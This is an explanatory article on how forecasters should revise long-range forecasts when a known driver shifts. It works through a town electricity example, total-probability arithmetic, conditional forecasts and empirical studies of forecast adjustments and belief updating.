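# How to revise a long-range forecast when a known major driver changes

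## What is a driver shift, and what can a forecaster do about it?

A long-range forecast estimates how large something will be, or when something will happen, years or decades from now. Statistical offices forecast population, energy agencies forecast electricity demand, climate scientists forecast temperature, and in recent years a few research groups have published forecasts of AI progress. No forecaster can model everything that affects these quantities, so each forecast rests on assumptions about a few large causes, such as birth rates and migration for population, greenhouse gas emissions for temperature, and computing power for AI. Sooner or later one of these assumptions goes out of date, for example because a government repeals an emissions law or a supply of chips runs out. People who relied on the forecast then want to know whether it is still valid.

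A *driver* is a cause whose path largely determines the quantity a forecaster wants to predict. A *driver shift* is a change in a driver's level or growth rate that the forecaster knows about or has strong evidence for. This requirement distinguishes the subject from the statistical problem of detecting a change from the data alone. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2025) make the same distinction in *Forecasting interrupted time series*. They start from a disruption that everyone knows has happened, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and look for a sensible forecast of what comes next.

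A hypothetical town uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year, and its use is growing 2% a year. One factory uses 20 GWh of that, and its owner has announced that it is about to close. If the forecaster ignores the closure, the forecast for ten years from now is 100 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 122 GWh. Subtracting the factory's use first and applying the same growth to the remaining 80 GWh gives about 98 GWh.

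An engineer needs the number to decide whether to build a second power line. Engineers actually size lines for the busiest hour of the year, but suppose for simplicity that the existing line can deliver 110 GWh a year. The town will outgrow it in year five with the factory running, or in year seventeen without it.

### Forecasts, scenarios and conditions

The *central forecast* is the number, date or probability that a forecaster publishes as the main outlook. A *caveat* is a statement beside it that names something it leaves out. A *scenario* is a path worked out under one set of assumptions, which a forecaster may publish with or without a probability. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, acknowledge that the boundary between scenario and forecast is fuzzy, but they give a usable test. A forecast is a statement about the future that anyone can later check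 against events, while a scenario describes what should happen if its assumptions come about.

A *conditional forecast* predicts what will happen if a stated assumption holds, such as "122 GWh if the factory stays open". An *unconditional forecast* averages all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the forecaster thought the factory was as likely to close as to stay open, the unconditional forecast would be about 110 GWh, halfway between the two outcomes. An engineer who received only that average would conclude that her line was just about big enough, when it will actually be either comfortably big enough or clearly too small. The average is therefore most useful to her when the forecaster also publishes the outcomes that went into it.

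A different weakness of conditional forecasts on their own is that they don't tell readers which outcome to expect. *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* (Faust and Leeper, 2005) illustrates this with a long bus journey. A passenger asks the bus driver how long the trip will take. She could reply that it usually takes 45 hours. Instead she says that at 60 miles an hour it would take 48 hours on average, and at 80 miles an hour 40 hours, allowing for a one percent chance of a collision. Both statements are true, but the passenger still does not know when he will arrive. To estimate that, he would need to know how she weighs time against safety, how the risk of a crash rises with speed, and how long a crash would delay the bus.

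Every forecaster holds some causes fixed, but Faust and Leeper call a point forecast conditional only when it deliberately assumes something contrary to what the forecaster expects. If the assumed path of a cause is the forecaster's best guess, they call the forecast unconditional. By that standard, a forecaster who has read the factory owner's announcement and still publishes 122 GWh has issued a conditional forecast without stating the condition.

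### Other reasons a forecast changes

Published forecasts also change when no driver has shifted. New outcome data may arrive, such as meter readings showing that the town used 103 GWh in a year when the forecaster expected 102, so the next forecast starts from a higher base. The measure may change. If the electricity company begins to count the power that households generate on their own roofs, the forecast rises even though people are using no more electricity. Or the forecaster may change the model, for example by replacing the single 2% growth rate with separate estimates for homes, shops and industry.

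Revisions to old data make these categories harder to tell apart. Statistical offices revise economic output figures after first publishing them. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) points out that a forecast's measured accuracy therefore depends on which version of the data the evaluator uses.

Forecasters need to keep the reasons apart partly because one event can enter a forecast twice. Suppose the forecaster removes the factory from the forecast in January. In December the meters show 82 GWh, far below the old forecast of 102. A colleague who treats the low reading as new information and cuts the forecast again has counted the closure twice, as a driver shift and as a surprise in the data. A driver shift is *already included* when the existing forecast accounts for its probability and effect. OTexts' *4.7 Judgmental adjustments*, from an online forecasting textbook, similarly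 recommends adjusting a statistical forecast only for important information that the model does not already incorporate.

### Temporary shocks, level shifts and growth shifts

How much a driver shift matters ten years out depends on how long its effect lasts and whether the effect grows. A *temporary shock* passes. A *level shift* is a one-off rise or fall that leaves the growth rate unchanged. A *growth shift* changes the growth rate, so its effect gets larger further into the forecast. The table shows some cases for the town, in GWh a year.

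| What happens | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 102 | 122 | 149 |
| A strike halts the factory for half of year 1 | 92 | 122 | 149 |
| The factory closes | 82 | 98 | 119 |
| The factory stays, but growth falls to 1% a year | 101 | 110 | 122 |
| The factory closes and growth falls to 1% a year | 81 | 88 | 98 |

In year one the strike reduces demand ten times as much as slower growth does, but by year ten it no longer affects the forecast. The closure takes away a fifth of the town's demand in every year. Slower growth takes away only 1 GWh at first and does not overtake the closure until year 23. An engineer planning a line that has to last decades would rank the three events almost entirely wrong by looking only at next year's demand.

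Statisticians have a standard way to represent each shape. *5.3 Some useful predictors*, a section of a forecasting textbook, describes a "spike" variable that equals one in the affected period and zero in all others, a "step" variable that switches from zero to one and stays there, and a trend line that bends at the date of the change. SAS's *Using Predictor Variables*, a guide to statistical software, gives a strike as its example of a single-period event and a tax rate increase as its example of a step.

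Temporary shocks can last longer than one period, as when a volcanic eruption cools the climate for a few years. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar describe the simplest such case as a level shift when the disruption starts and an opposite one when it ends. They warn that a forecaster who models a disruption this way assumes that conditions afterwards will resemble those before, and will state too narrow a range of outcomes if some of the effect lasts. For example, some of the factory's customers might leave during a strike and never come back.

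A *structural break* is a lasting change in the process that produces a series. Level shifts and growth shifts are structural breaks if they last. After a break, the trend fitted to earlier data is wrong.

A forecaster may know that a driver has shifted or only suspect it. They know if the owner has signed an announcement, but can only suspect if they have heard a rumour in the canteen or seen two months of low meter readings. A forecaster who knows of a shift may still not know its full effects. After the announcement, they know that 20 GWh of demand will go, but not whether another firm will take over the site or whether the laid-off workers will leave town and take their households' demand with them.

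Hendry and Pretis show how wrong this can be, using artificial data from their own equations. They raised one variable, as a policy agency might, while letting the public's reaction weaken that variable's effect until it cancelled the policy. Their model, fitted to the earlier data, still projected a clear gap between the paths with and without the policy, but the outcomes on the two paths were essentially the same. A scenario's gap matches a real difference only if the model's other relationships stay the same when the driver changes. The town's gap of 24 GWh between 122 and 98 depends on the other 80 GWh growing at 2% whatever happens to the factory.

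### Four responses to the factory closure

The forecaster who has read the announcement can add a caveat, publish a side scenario, revise the central forecast, or reissue the forecast under a stated condition.

Adding a caveat takes the least work. The forecaster leaves the 122 GWh figure in place and adds a note that it excludes the effect of the factory's closure. An engineer who uses the number without reading the note will have a second line ready by year five, about twelve years before the town needs it. An engineer who reads the note will know that 122 GWh is too high, but not by how much.

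Suppose she looks up the factory's consumption and subtracts 20, which gives 102. That is right if the forecaster expected the factory to stay at 20, which would mean the rest of the town was forecast to grow at nearly 2.5% a year. But if the forecaster expected the factory's use to grow with the town's, the factory made up 24 GWh of the forecast for year ten, and the answer is 98. She cannot tell which is correct, because only the forecaster has the breakdown. Her line can carry 110 GWh, so the difference does not affect her decision, but it would if the line could carry only 100. A caveat that states the size of the effect is therefore much more useful than one that names only the cause.

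A side scenario shows her the size of the effect but not how likely it is. The forecaster keeps 122 as the central forecast and publishes a second path, labelled "factory closes", that reaches 98. Forecasters often use scenarios to explore extremes, and as OTexts' *4.5 Scenario forecasting* notes, each one may have a low probability. Seeing 98 beside a headline of 122, she will reasonably treat the closure as the less likely outcome. She might apply for planning permission for the new line and put off construction. That would be sensible if the closure were only a rumour, but after a signed announcement it is the more likely outcome, and the layout makes it look like the less likely one.

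A forecast can also include too many scenarios. Coroneo, writing about central banks, observes that as the number of risks grows, it becomes harder to choose which ones to show, and the main message can get lost. But scenarios are better than a headline number at prompting people to act. Hendry and Pretis recall that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, suggestions that half a million people might die under the British government's existing policy led the government to change it, and far fewer people died in the first wave. If the town council reads the closure scenario and persuades the owner to stay, nobody should count the scenario as a failed prediction.

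Moving the central forecast changes the headline figure to 98 GWh. The engineer then postpones the second line, which is the right decision if the factory does close. Australia's energy market operator, AEMO, has revised a gas forecast in this way. Energy Connects' *Australia Dials Back Forecast for Natural Gas Shortfall in South* reports that AEMO attributed the smaller shortfall to factory closures and to households switching to electricity, and in part to a two-year delay in closing the country's largest coal-fired power plant.

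Such revisions are easier when the forecaster tracks large customers individually. AEMO forecasts the electricity use of large industrial sites separately from that of other businesses. In a methodology update, AEMO (2025) gives more weight to prospective large sites, using surveys of industrial customers.

Moving the headline forecast also carries risks. If a buyer rescues the factory at the last minute, the town will outgrow the line in year five after all, and the engineer may have too little time to build another. She may also have heard about the closure on the local news. Unless the forecaster states that 98 already accounts for the closure, she could subtract the factory a second time and plan for 78.

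Reissuing the forecast under a stated condition changes the headline claim, but not necessarily the number. The forecaster publishes "122 GWh if the factory stays open", or "98 GWh if it closes this year and the rest of the town grows as before". The condition is part of the main outlook, rather than a side scenario published next to it. The engineer has to judge how likely the condition is. That suits her if she knows more about the factory than the forecaster does, or if her own company is negotiating to keep it open. Otherwise she is in the same position as the bus passenger.

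The forecaster can convert a forecast made under one condition into a forecast under another if she knows how strongly the driver acts. In Faust and Leeper's model, the difference between two conditional forecasts is a fixed coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two assumptions. In the town, each GWh of factory demand today adds 1.22 GWh to the year-ten forecast, so removing 20 GWh lowers the forecast by about 24 GWh. This calculation doesn't give her the probability that the factory closes. A conditional forecast also can't be tested if its condition isn't met, so if the factory closes, no one can check whether demand would have reached 122 GWh with it open.

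The engineer would need something different from the forecaster depending on whether the shift was a signed closure, a rumour of one, a six-month strike or a slow decline in growth, and no single response obviously suits all four. Forecasters of climate, economies, energy and population have had to decide which response fits each kind of shift, and forecasters of AI progress now face the same choice.

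## When should the central forecast move, and when is a caveat enough?

The town's unconditional forecast of 110 GWh averaged two equally likely outcomes. A forecast of whether something will happen works the same way. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a new technology reaches some milestone within ten years. The main driver is research spending, which may keep growing as it has or may slow down. The forecaster puts the probability that the growth continues at 0.7, and the chance of reaching the milestone in that case at 0.6. If spending slows, which has a probability of 0.3, the chance is 0.2.

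The *law of total probability* combines these into one unconditional forecast:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | d) × P(d)

Y is the milestone, d is a possible state of the driver, and P(Y | d) is the probability of Y if the driver is in state d. The Σ means "add up over all the states", which must cover every possibility without overlapping. Here the sum is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48.

Now the forecaster learns that spending has slowed. The probability of a slowdown becomes 1, so the forecast becomes 0.2. Keeping 0.48 and adding a caveat about the slowdown would be wrong, because 0.42 of the 0.48 came from the possibility of continued spending, which is now ruled out. Nor is 0.48 the forecast for continued spending, which was 0.6. As with the factory, a reader can't use the caveat to work out the correct forecast. Another forecaster could have reached 0.48 by giving the slowdown even odds,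 with a 0.56 chance of the milestone without it and 0.40 with it, and the correct forecast after the news would then be 0.40.

News often makes a change more likely without making it certain, and then the forecast should move part of the way. For example, if the forecast is 0.6 without a slowdown and 0.2 with one, and a leaked budget raises the probability of a slowdown from 0.3 to 0.6, the overall forecast falls from 0.48 to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36.

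The same arithmetic shows that a forecast can account for a possible slowdown to a greater or lesser degree. The original forecast of 0.48 gave the slowdown a probability of 0.3, and it still had to fall by 0.28 when the slowdown came. A forecaster who had put that probability at 0.95 would have published 0.22 and would need to lower it by only 0.02. One who had ignored the possibility would have published 0.6 and would need to lower it by 0.4. Having already considered a slowdown therefore justifies leaving the number alone only if the forecaster thought it nearly certain.

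### Why revisions should not be predictable

Before the news, the forecaster in the example sees a 0.7 chance that the forecast will rise by 0.12, to 0.6, and a 0.3 chance that it will fall by 0.28, to 0.2. The average revision is 0.7 × 0.12 − 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084 − 0.084 = 0. The average is zero for any probability forecast that follows the law of total probability. A forecaster who expects next month's number to be lower on average already has a reason to lower today's.

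Revisions can average zero even when, as here, a small rise is more than twice as likely as a large fall. For the average to be zero, the forecaster has to revise even when nothing happens. If a slowdown could have come this year and didn't, the forecast should usually edge upwards. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate this with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. An observer's confidence in him should rise slightly after each quiet day and drop to zero after a gaffe. If a forecaster lowers the number after bad news but never raises it after quiet periods, the forecasts will drift predictably down.

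Forecasters can also create a predictable drift by responding to one piece of news a little at a time, for example by moving from 0.48 to 0.40, then 0.30, then 0.20. Anyone who noticed the habit could predict the next cut from the last one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available at the time. His weaker, testable version requires that revisions and errors be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. He ran 51 such tests on economic, energy and oil-price forecasts, and in 50 of them revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones.

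Augenblick and Rabin offer a different test, which compares how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much uncertainty it removes. Write π for the probability at each date. Then:

- movement, m = Σ (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)², the sum of the squared changes
- uncertainty at date t, uₜ = πₜ(1 − πₜ), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1
- uncertainty reduction, r = u at the start minus u at the end

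If the forecaster updates correctly, expected movement (m) equals expected uncertainty reduction (r). In the milestone example, expected movement is 0.7 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.28² = 0.0336. Uncertainty falls from 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496 to an average of 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.216, a reduction of also 0.0336.

The proof uses the fact that, over a single step, m − r equals (2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁). The forecaster knows the first factor at date t. The second is the revision with its sign reversed, and revisions average zero, so the product also averages zero.

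To test a set of n forecast changes, Augenblick and Rabin calculate Z = √n × (average m − average r) / s, where s is the standard deviation of the differences m − r. For a forecaster who updates correctly, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 is suspicious. They advise using the test only if total movement across the data is at least 3. For a single forecast that starts at 0.5 and runs until the outcome is known, they show that total movement should exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Six swings between 0.2 and 0.8 would exceed 2.07.

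The test has two gaps that matter when a driver shifts. The first is that it requires a known scale, which probabilities have because they lie between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of central forecasts for a quantity such as electricity demand could come from correct updating, however erratic the sequence is. The test therefore works on such forecasts only if the forecaster also publishes a variance, or at least limits on the possible outcomes.

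The other is that a forecaster who ignores news still passes, because their numbers look the same as those of someone who never received it. The test would therefore miss the forecaster who left 0.48 in place with a caveat. To catch that mistake, an evaluator has to collect forecasts made after known slowdowns and compare them with outcomes. Milestones given a 0.48 chance would be reached only about a fifth of the time. Croushore (2025) runs this kind of check on economic growth forecasts, testing whether their errors are related to earlier changes in monetary policy. He finds any inefficiency difficult to exploit in real time, so even a pattern in past errors may not help improve the next forecast.

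### How the horizon changes the size of the revision

Suppose a quantity has been growing fourfold a year and then slows to twofold. After h years the old forecast is too high by a factor of 4ʰ / 2ʰ = 2ʰ, which is 2 after one year and 32 after five. The old forecast had the quantity rising 1,024-fold by year five (4⁵), but at the new rate that takes until year ten (2¹⁰). Every milestone now takes twice as long, so one six months away slips by six months and one twenty years away slips by twenty years.

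A one-off loss of 20%, with growth still at fourfold, works like the factory closure and leaves the outcome at 80% of the old forecast at every horizon. Every milestone slips by about two months, the time fourfold growth needs to make up the loss. If the loss is temporary and halves each year, the old forecast is nearly right again by year five.

| Outcome as a share of the old forecast | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
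|---|---|---|---|
| Growth falls from 4x to 2x a year | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| One-off loss of 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Loss of 20% that halves every year | 90% | 99.4% | 99.98% |

A temporary growth shift causes a permanent level shift. If annual growth drops from fourfold to twofold for one year and then recovers, the quantity stays at half the old forecast from then on, and later milestones slip by six months. A forecaster who hears of a slowdown therefore needs to estimate both how deep it is and how long it will last.

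Central banks often base their forecasts on a path for interest rates that they don't expect to happen. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, note that treating such a forecast as unconditional may be reasonable over a very short horizon, if the assumed path is close to the expected one or the economy responds little in that time. Both conditions are less likely to hold over longer horizons. In the paper's equations, each extra quarter in which the assumed rate differs from the expected one adds another term to the gap between the conditional and unconditional forecasts.

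The forecaster also has to compare the effect with the forecast's ordinary error, which changes with the horizon. Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, note that a rational forecaster's average squared error should increase the further ahead they forecast. Suppose the typical error is a factor of 1.5 one year ahead and each later year adds an independent error of the same size. Because independent errors partly cancel, the typical error grows to a factor of about 2.5 after five years and 3.6 after ten. The 20% loss makes the old forecast too high by a factor of 1.25 at any horizon, which matters less as the typical error grows. The fall in growth makes it too high by a factor of 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. The contrast would be weaker if the forecaster had been unsure of the growth rate from the start, because that error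 also compounds.

Forecasters often publish a date instead of a quantity, usually the *median*, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. They can't average medians the way they average probabilities. Suppose the 1,024-fold milestone is equally likely to arrive at any moment between years 3 and 7 if growth continues, and between years 8 and 12 if growth slows. The two medians are 5 and 10, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an average of 6.5. But the median of the combined forecast is about 5.9, because the chance that growth continued and the milestone arrived by then is one half.

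This median can also jump. It moves from 6.9 to 8.1 if the probability of a slowdown goes from 0.49 to 0.51. Revisions to a median also don't have to average zero. In this example, the median is 5.9 before the news and averages 6.5 afterwards. A forecaster who publishes dates should therefore combine the probabilities year by year before reading off the median.

### Four questions about a driver shift

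All this fits into a short formula. Let p be the probability that the old forecast gave to the shift and q its probability now. Let a be the forecast for some horizon without the shift, and b the forecast with it. The old forecast was (1 − p)a + pb and the new one is (1 − q)a + qb. Subtracting gives:

revision = (q − p) × (b − a)

In the milestone example this is (1 − 0.3) × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.28, as before. To use the formula, the forecaster has to answer four questions:

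1. How large is the effect, b − a, compared with the forecast's usual error at that horizon?
2. Will the effect still be there at that horizon, and will it have grown or faded?
3. How probable is the shift now (q)?
4. How much of it did the old forecast already include (p)?

The table applies them to the town's forecast for year ten, which was 122 GWh. Suppose forecasts this far ahead are typically wrong by 10 GWh.

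| Driver shift | p | q | Effect in year 10 (GWh) | Revision (GWh) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed closure | 0 | 1 | −24 | −24 | Move the central forecast |
| Closure that the forecast already treated as 90% likely | 0.9 | 1 | −24 | −2 | Add a caveat |
| Rumour of closure | 0 | 0.3 | −24 | −7 | Publish a scenario with its probability, and move the central forecast by 7 |
| Six-month strike | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Add a caveat |
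| Growth falls from 2% to 1% | 0 | 1 | −11 | −11 | Move the central forecast |

The right response can differ between years of the same forecast. The strike doesn't require a change to the year-ten figure, but it lowers the year-one figure by 10 GWh. The usual error is much smaller in year one, so the forecaster should change that figure. The fall in growth lowers the year-ten figure by about as much as the usual error, but by year twenty the reduction is 27 GWh.

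The formula sets no minimum size for a revision, since even a change of 2 GWh makes the forecast slightly better on average. But each revision takes work, and readers may mistake a trivial change for an important one. A caveat is enough when the revision is small compared with the usual error and wouldn't change what readers do. The engineer's existing line can carry 110 GWh, so a 2 GWh revision makes no difference to her when the forecast is 122 GWh, but lowering it from 111 to 109 GWh would.

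Small revisions also add up. Ten omitted shifts that would each lower a forecast by 2% would together lower it by about 18%, and a list of ten caveats doesn't show that total. The forecaster should combine the effects before deciding they are too small to matter.

Sometimes the forecaster knows that a driver has changed but not which way the effect will go. For example, a factory's new owner might expand production and use more power, or automate it and use less. If the two possibilities roughly balance, the forecaster can keep the central number but should widen the published range.

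### The case for conditional forecasts

The formula requires a probability for the driver, and some forecasters would rather not give one. One argument is that they have no sound basis for it. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* that central banks face "deep uncertainty", meaning that policymakers can't agree on a model of the economy, let alone on the odds. They report that the Bank of Canada replaced its usual single forecast in April 2025 with two scenarios without probabilities, because uncertainty about US trade policy would have made any central forecast look more precise than it was. The Bank of England replaced its central forecast with three scenarios in April 2026, during an energy shock in the Middle East.

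Giving a separate forecast for each scenario is also more useful when the readers control the driver. A committee about to set interest rates needs to know what will happen under each choice, rather than what its staff expect it to decide. If a government were deciding whether to cut the research budget in the milestone example, the separate forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2 would show how much the cut would matter, while the combined forecast of 0.48 would be no use to it. Faust and Wright suggest that central banks assume a path for interest rates partly because staff may not want to forecast the decisions of the people they work for. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, faces a similar choice over whether to include a deliberate slowdown.

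This use of conditional forecasts requires care because the cause of a slowdown can matter as much as the slowdown. If research budgets usually shrink because the research is going badly, the 0.2 partly reflects that poor progress. A government that cut a healthy programme might lower the chance by less. Faust and Wright's method for converting one forecast into another assumes a modest policy change and an economy that responds in proportion, and neither assumption is safe for a large shift.

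Conditional forecasts are also easier to compare over time. If each year's forecast assumes that the factory stays open, a rise from 122 to 125 GWh must come from the rest of the town. In an unconditional forecast, the same rise might only mean that the forecaster now thinks the factory is less likely to close. But the comparison works only if the forecaster applies the condition. Faust and Wright report that several economists were puzzled by the Bank of England's forecasts, which at the time assumed constant interest rates. The forecasts tended to show inflation returning to target within two years, as if the Bank never expected to need a rate change, although it changed rates often.

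A conditional forecast separates the forecaster's own mistakes from events outside their field. In *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, Zarnowitz acknowledges the argument that economists should answer more for wrong models than for wrong assumptions about outside events. He adds that the public doesn't make this distinction and judges the profession largely by whether its predictions come true.

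The main practical objection to conditional forecasts is that most users act on the headline number, whatever condition the forecaster attached to it. Zarnowitz's remark supports this only indirectly, since he is describing how people judge economists, not how they use a particular figure. But the objection is plausible for readers who, like the engineer, can't judge the condition themselves.

The engineer still needs a probability even if the forecaster refuses to give one. Suppose that building a line the town turns out not to need would waste £4 million, and that lacking one it does need would cost £6 million. She should build if the chance of needing it is above 0.4. Whatever she decides, she is acting as though she knew which side of 0.4 the chance was on. If the forecaster knows more about the factory than she does, even a rough estimate would help, and "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9"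 would be enough to justify building.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. Faust and Wright tried to test 85 sets of Federal Reserve forecasts and 22 from the Bank of England. They found that an evaluator who ignores the condition can miss real faults and find false ones. They concluded that serious weaknesses could go unnoticed for a long time, even with methods designed to test conditional forecasts. *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, notes that conditional forecasting is common but that little research has been done on how to evaluate it.

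The case for a conditional forecast is strongest while the condition is still undecided, especially when the readers will decide it, and much weaker once the driver has shifted. "A 0.6 chance if spending keeps growing" remains true after spending has slowed, but nobody can use it to plan. According to the encyclopedia entry *Prediction and Forecasting, Economic*, a prediction is meaningless if it relies on entirely improbable conditions, and this objection is stronger still when the condition has already failed. The only remaining reason to keep the old forecast is comparability, which the forecaster can preserve by putting the old series in an appendix.

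### Publishing both, with weights

A forecaster can avoid choosing by publishing the conditional forecasts, the probability of each condition and the average: 0.6 if spending continues (70% likely), 0.2 if it slows (30% likely), and 0.48 overall. Readers who want a single number can use 0.48, and a government that controls the budget can compare 0.6 with 0.2. A reader who thinks a slowdown is 50% likely can recalculate the average as 0.40. If spending does slow, everyone can switch to 0.2 without waiting for a new edition.

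Some forecasters already do something like this. Adrian and colleagues report that private firms such as Oxford Economics and Moody's Analytics often attach probabilities to their scenarios, because clients want one figure that accounts for risk. Staff at the New York Fed used their judgment to do the same in internal briefings. The Federal Reserve Board's staff did not attach probabilities to the scenarios in their December 2018 briefing. The same chapter included a probability distribution, but without explanations, so policymakers could not tell from either how likely a financial recession was.

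Adrian and colleagues tried to connect the two, using a method from *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025). The method weights a central forecast and a set of scenarios so that their mixture is as close as possible to a separate probability distribution. They applied it to the Board's forecasts from December 2007, the month a severe US recession began. The central forecast was 1.3% growth over the following year. In the worst scenario, a credit crunch, the economy shrank by 0.4%.

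The weights depended heavily on which distribution they were chosen to match. New York Fed staff had in effect put the chance of a shrinking economy at 25%, and matching their distribution gave the credit crunch scenario a weight of 0.24. Matching a survey of professional forecasters, which implied a 7% chance, gave it a weight of 0.01. The method didn't let any scenario outweigh the central forecast. The credit crunch reached that limit at 0.24, so its weight might otherwise have been higher.

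The exercise also showed that the list of scenarios was incomplete. By the paper's measure of overlap, the best mixture matched only 69% of the New York Fed's distribution, compared with 58% for the central forecast alone. No scenario was as bad as the worst outcomes the New York staff thought possible. The law of total probability applies only when the scenarios cover every possibility, so a forecaster who publishes two or three should reserve some probability for "something else" and estimate what would happen in that case.

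Weights found this way usually aren't probabilities either. A scenario with a deeper housing slump received a weight of about 0.01 under both distributions because its growth figure of 0.9% was too close to the central forecast to improve the match. That weight doesn't mean a housing slump had a 1% chance. Adrian and colleagues treat the weights as probabilities only if a single model produces all the forecasts and the conditions cover every possibility without overlapping. Otherwise, a forecaster who wants to publish probabilities has to estimate them directly.

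A forecaster who isn't confident in one set of weights can publish a range. If the probability of a slowdown could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of the milestone is between 0.40 and 0.56. This is less precise than a single figure of 0.48 but much narrower than the 0.2 to 0.6 range from unweighted scenarios. Adrian and colleagues do much the same when policymakers disagree about which distribution to match, reporting the weights under each candidate and using the spread to measure how robust they are.

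Weights go out of date too. If the forecaster still gives a slowdown a 30% chance after it has happened, the headline stays at 0.48, repeating the original mistake. The forecaster can guard against this by defining the slowdown in advance, for example as two consecutive years of research spending growth below 5%. Readers can then see when the condition has been met, and they already have the replacement number.

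## Do forecasters revise well, and do readers take in caveats?

To calculate a revision, someone has to judge how probable a driver shift is and how large its effect will be. The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed when such a judgement should override a statistical rule in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In his best-known example, a rule gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the rule, because it doesn't account for broken legs. The signed closure of the factory is likewise a known fact that justifies overriding a statistical rule.

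Meehl's book also compared experts' predictions with those of statistical rules, and the rules did at least as well in almost every study he could find. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed later research and reported that clinicians who were free to override a rule saw too many exceptions, and that more of their changes were wrong than right. An expert nearly always knows something the model leaves out, so having such knowledge is a poor test of whether to override the model.

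### Which adjustments improve a forecast?

Companies that sell thousands of products routinely test whether people revise forecasts well. Software extrapolates past sales, and staff then change some of the forecasts because they know about a promotion, a lost customer or a heatwave. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared the software's forecasts and the adjusted ones with actual sales for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

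An earlier version of the paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. Three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast monthly, and their staff adjusted between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The fourth, a retailer, forecast weekly and adjusted about a tenth of its forecasts. The table shows the size of the errors as a percentage of actual sales, before and after adjustment. The means leave out the most extreme values.

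| Adjustment | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| Manufacturers, upward | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Retailer, downward | 41% | 29% | 25% | 21% |
| Retailer, upward | 32% | 65% | 21% | 43% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean error, so some very bad adjustments outweighed a slight general improvement. The retailer's upward adjustments roughly doubled both the median and the mean error.

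Staff often got even the direction wrong. When the retailer's staff made a smaller than usual upward adjustment, sales beat the software's forecast only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. For larger upward adjustments the figure was 61%. The manufacturers' staff were right 55% of the time with small upward adjustments and 74% with large ones. Downward adjustments did better in every group. Fildes and colleagues treat the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable staff thought their information was, and suggest that staff leave the forecast alone when the information is weak. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) ask business forecasters whether accuracy would change at all if they made half as many adjustments.

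These results support leaving a forecast unchanged when the revision would be small compared with the forecast's usual error. But the forecasts looked only one week or one month ahead, and a change in growth looks trivial over so short a period, as it did in the town's first year. A long-range forecaster using this rule would need to measure the size of a revision at the horizon readers care about.

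The retailer's software also forecast poorly. Assuming that sales would stay the same as last week was more accurate than both the software and the adjusted forecasts, so some adjustments may have been attempts to correct a bad model rather than responses to news. But that wouldn't explain why upward adjustments did so much worse than downward ones, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism. A forecaster whose employer would welcome higher demand has reason to double-check any news that seems to justify raising the forecast.

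### When do people react too much or too little?

Forecasters often have to infer a driver shift from signals such as meter readings. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this with coloured balls. A computer draws balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before any draw, it may switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each draw, participants state the probability that the switch has happened. They know the mix in both urns and the chance of a switch, so their answers can be compared with the correct probability.

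Suppose the first two balls are blue. The urns are 60% one colour and 40% the other, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%. There are three possible histories:

- the switch came before the first ball: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180
- it came between the two balls: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114
- there was no switch: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.1444

The probability that a switch has happened is the sum of the first two divided by the total, or 0.0294 / 0.1738 = 0.17. If the urns are split 90 to 10 and the chance of a switch before each draw is 20%, the probability after the same two balls is 0.96. Someone who answers 0.6 both times has overreacted in the first case and underreacted in the second.

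Massey and Wu found that people respond mainly to the signal and too little to how reliable it is and how often the system changes, an error they call *system neglect*. In their first experiment, the 40 participants generally revised their estimates too little. The shortfall was largest when the balls were most informative and switches most likely. In that condition, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 0.23 but raised it by only 0.12.

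A second experiment, with 32 participants, used sequences for which the correct final answer was always close to 0.5, so random errors near the ends of the scale could not produce the pattern on their own. People still overreacted when the balls were uninformative and switches rare, and underreacted in the opposite case.

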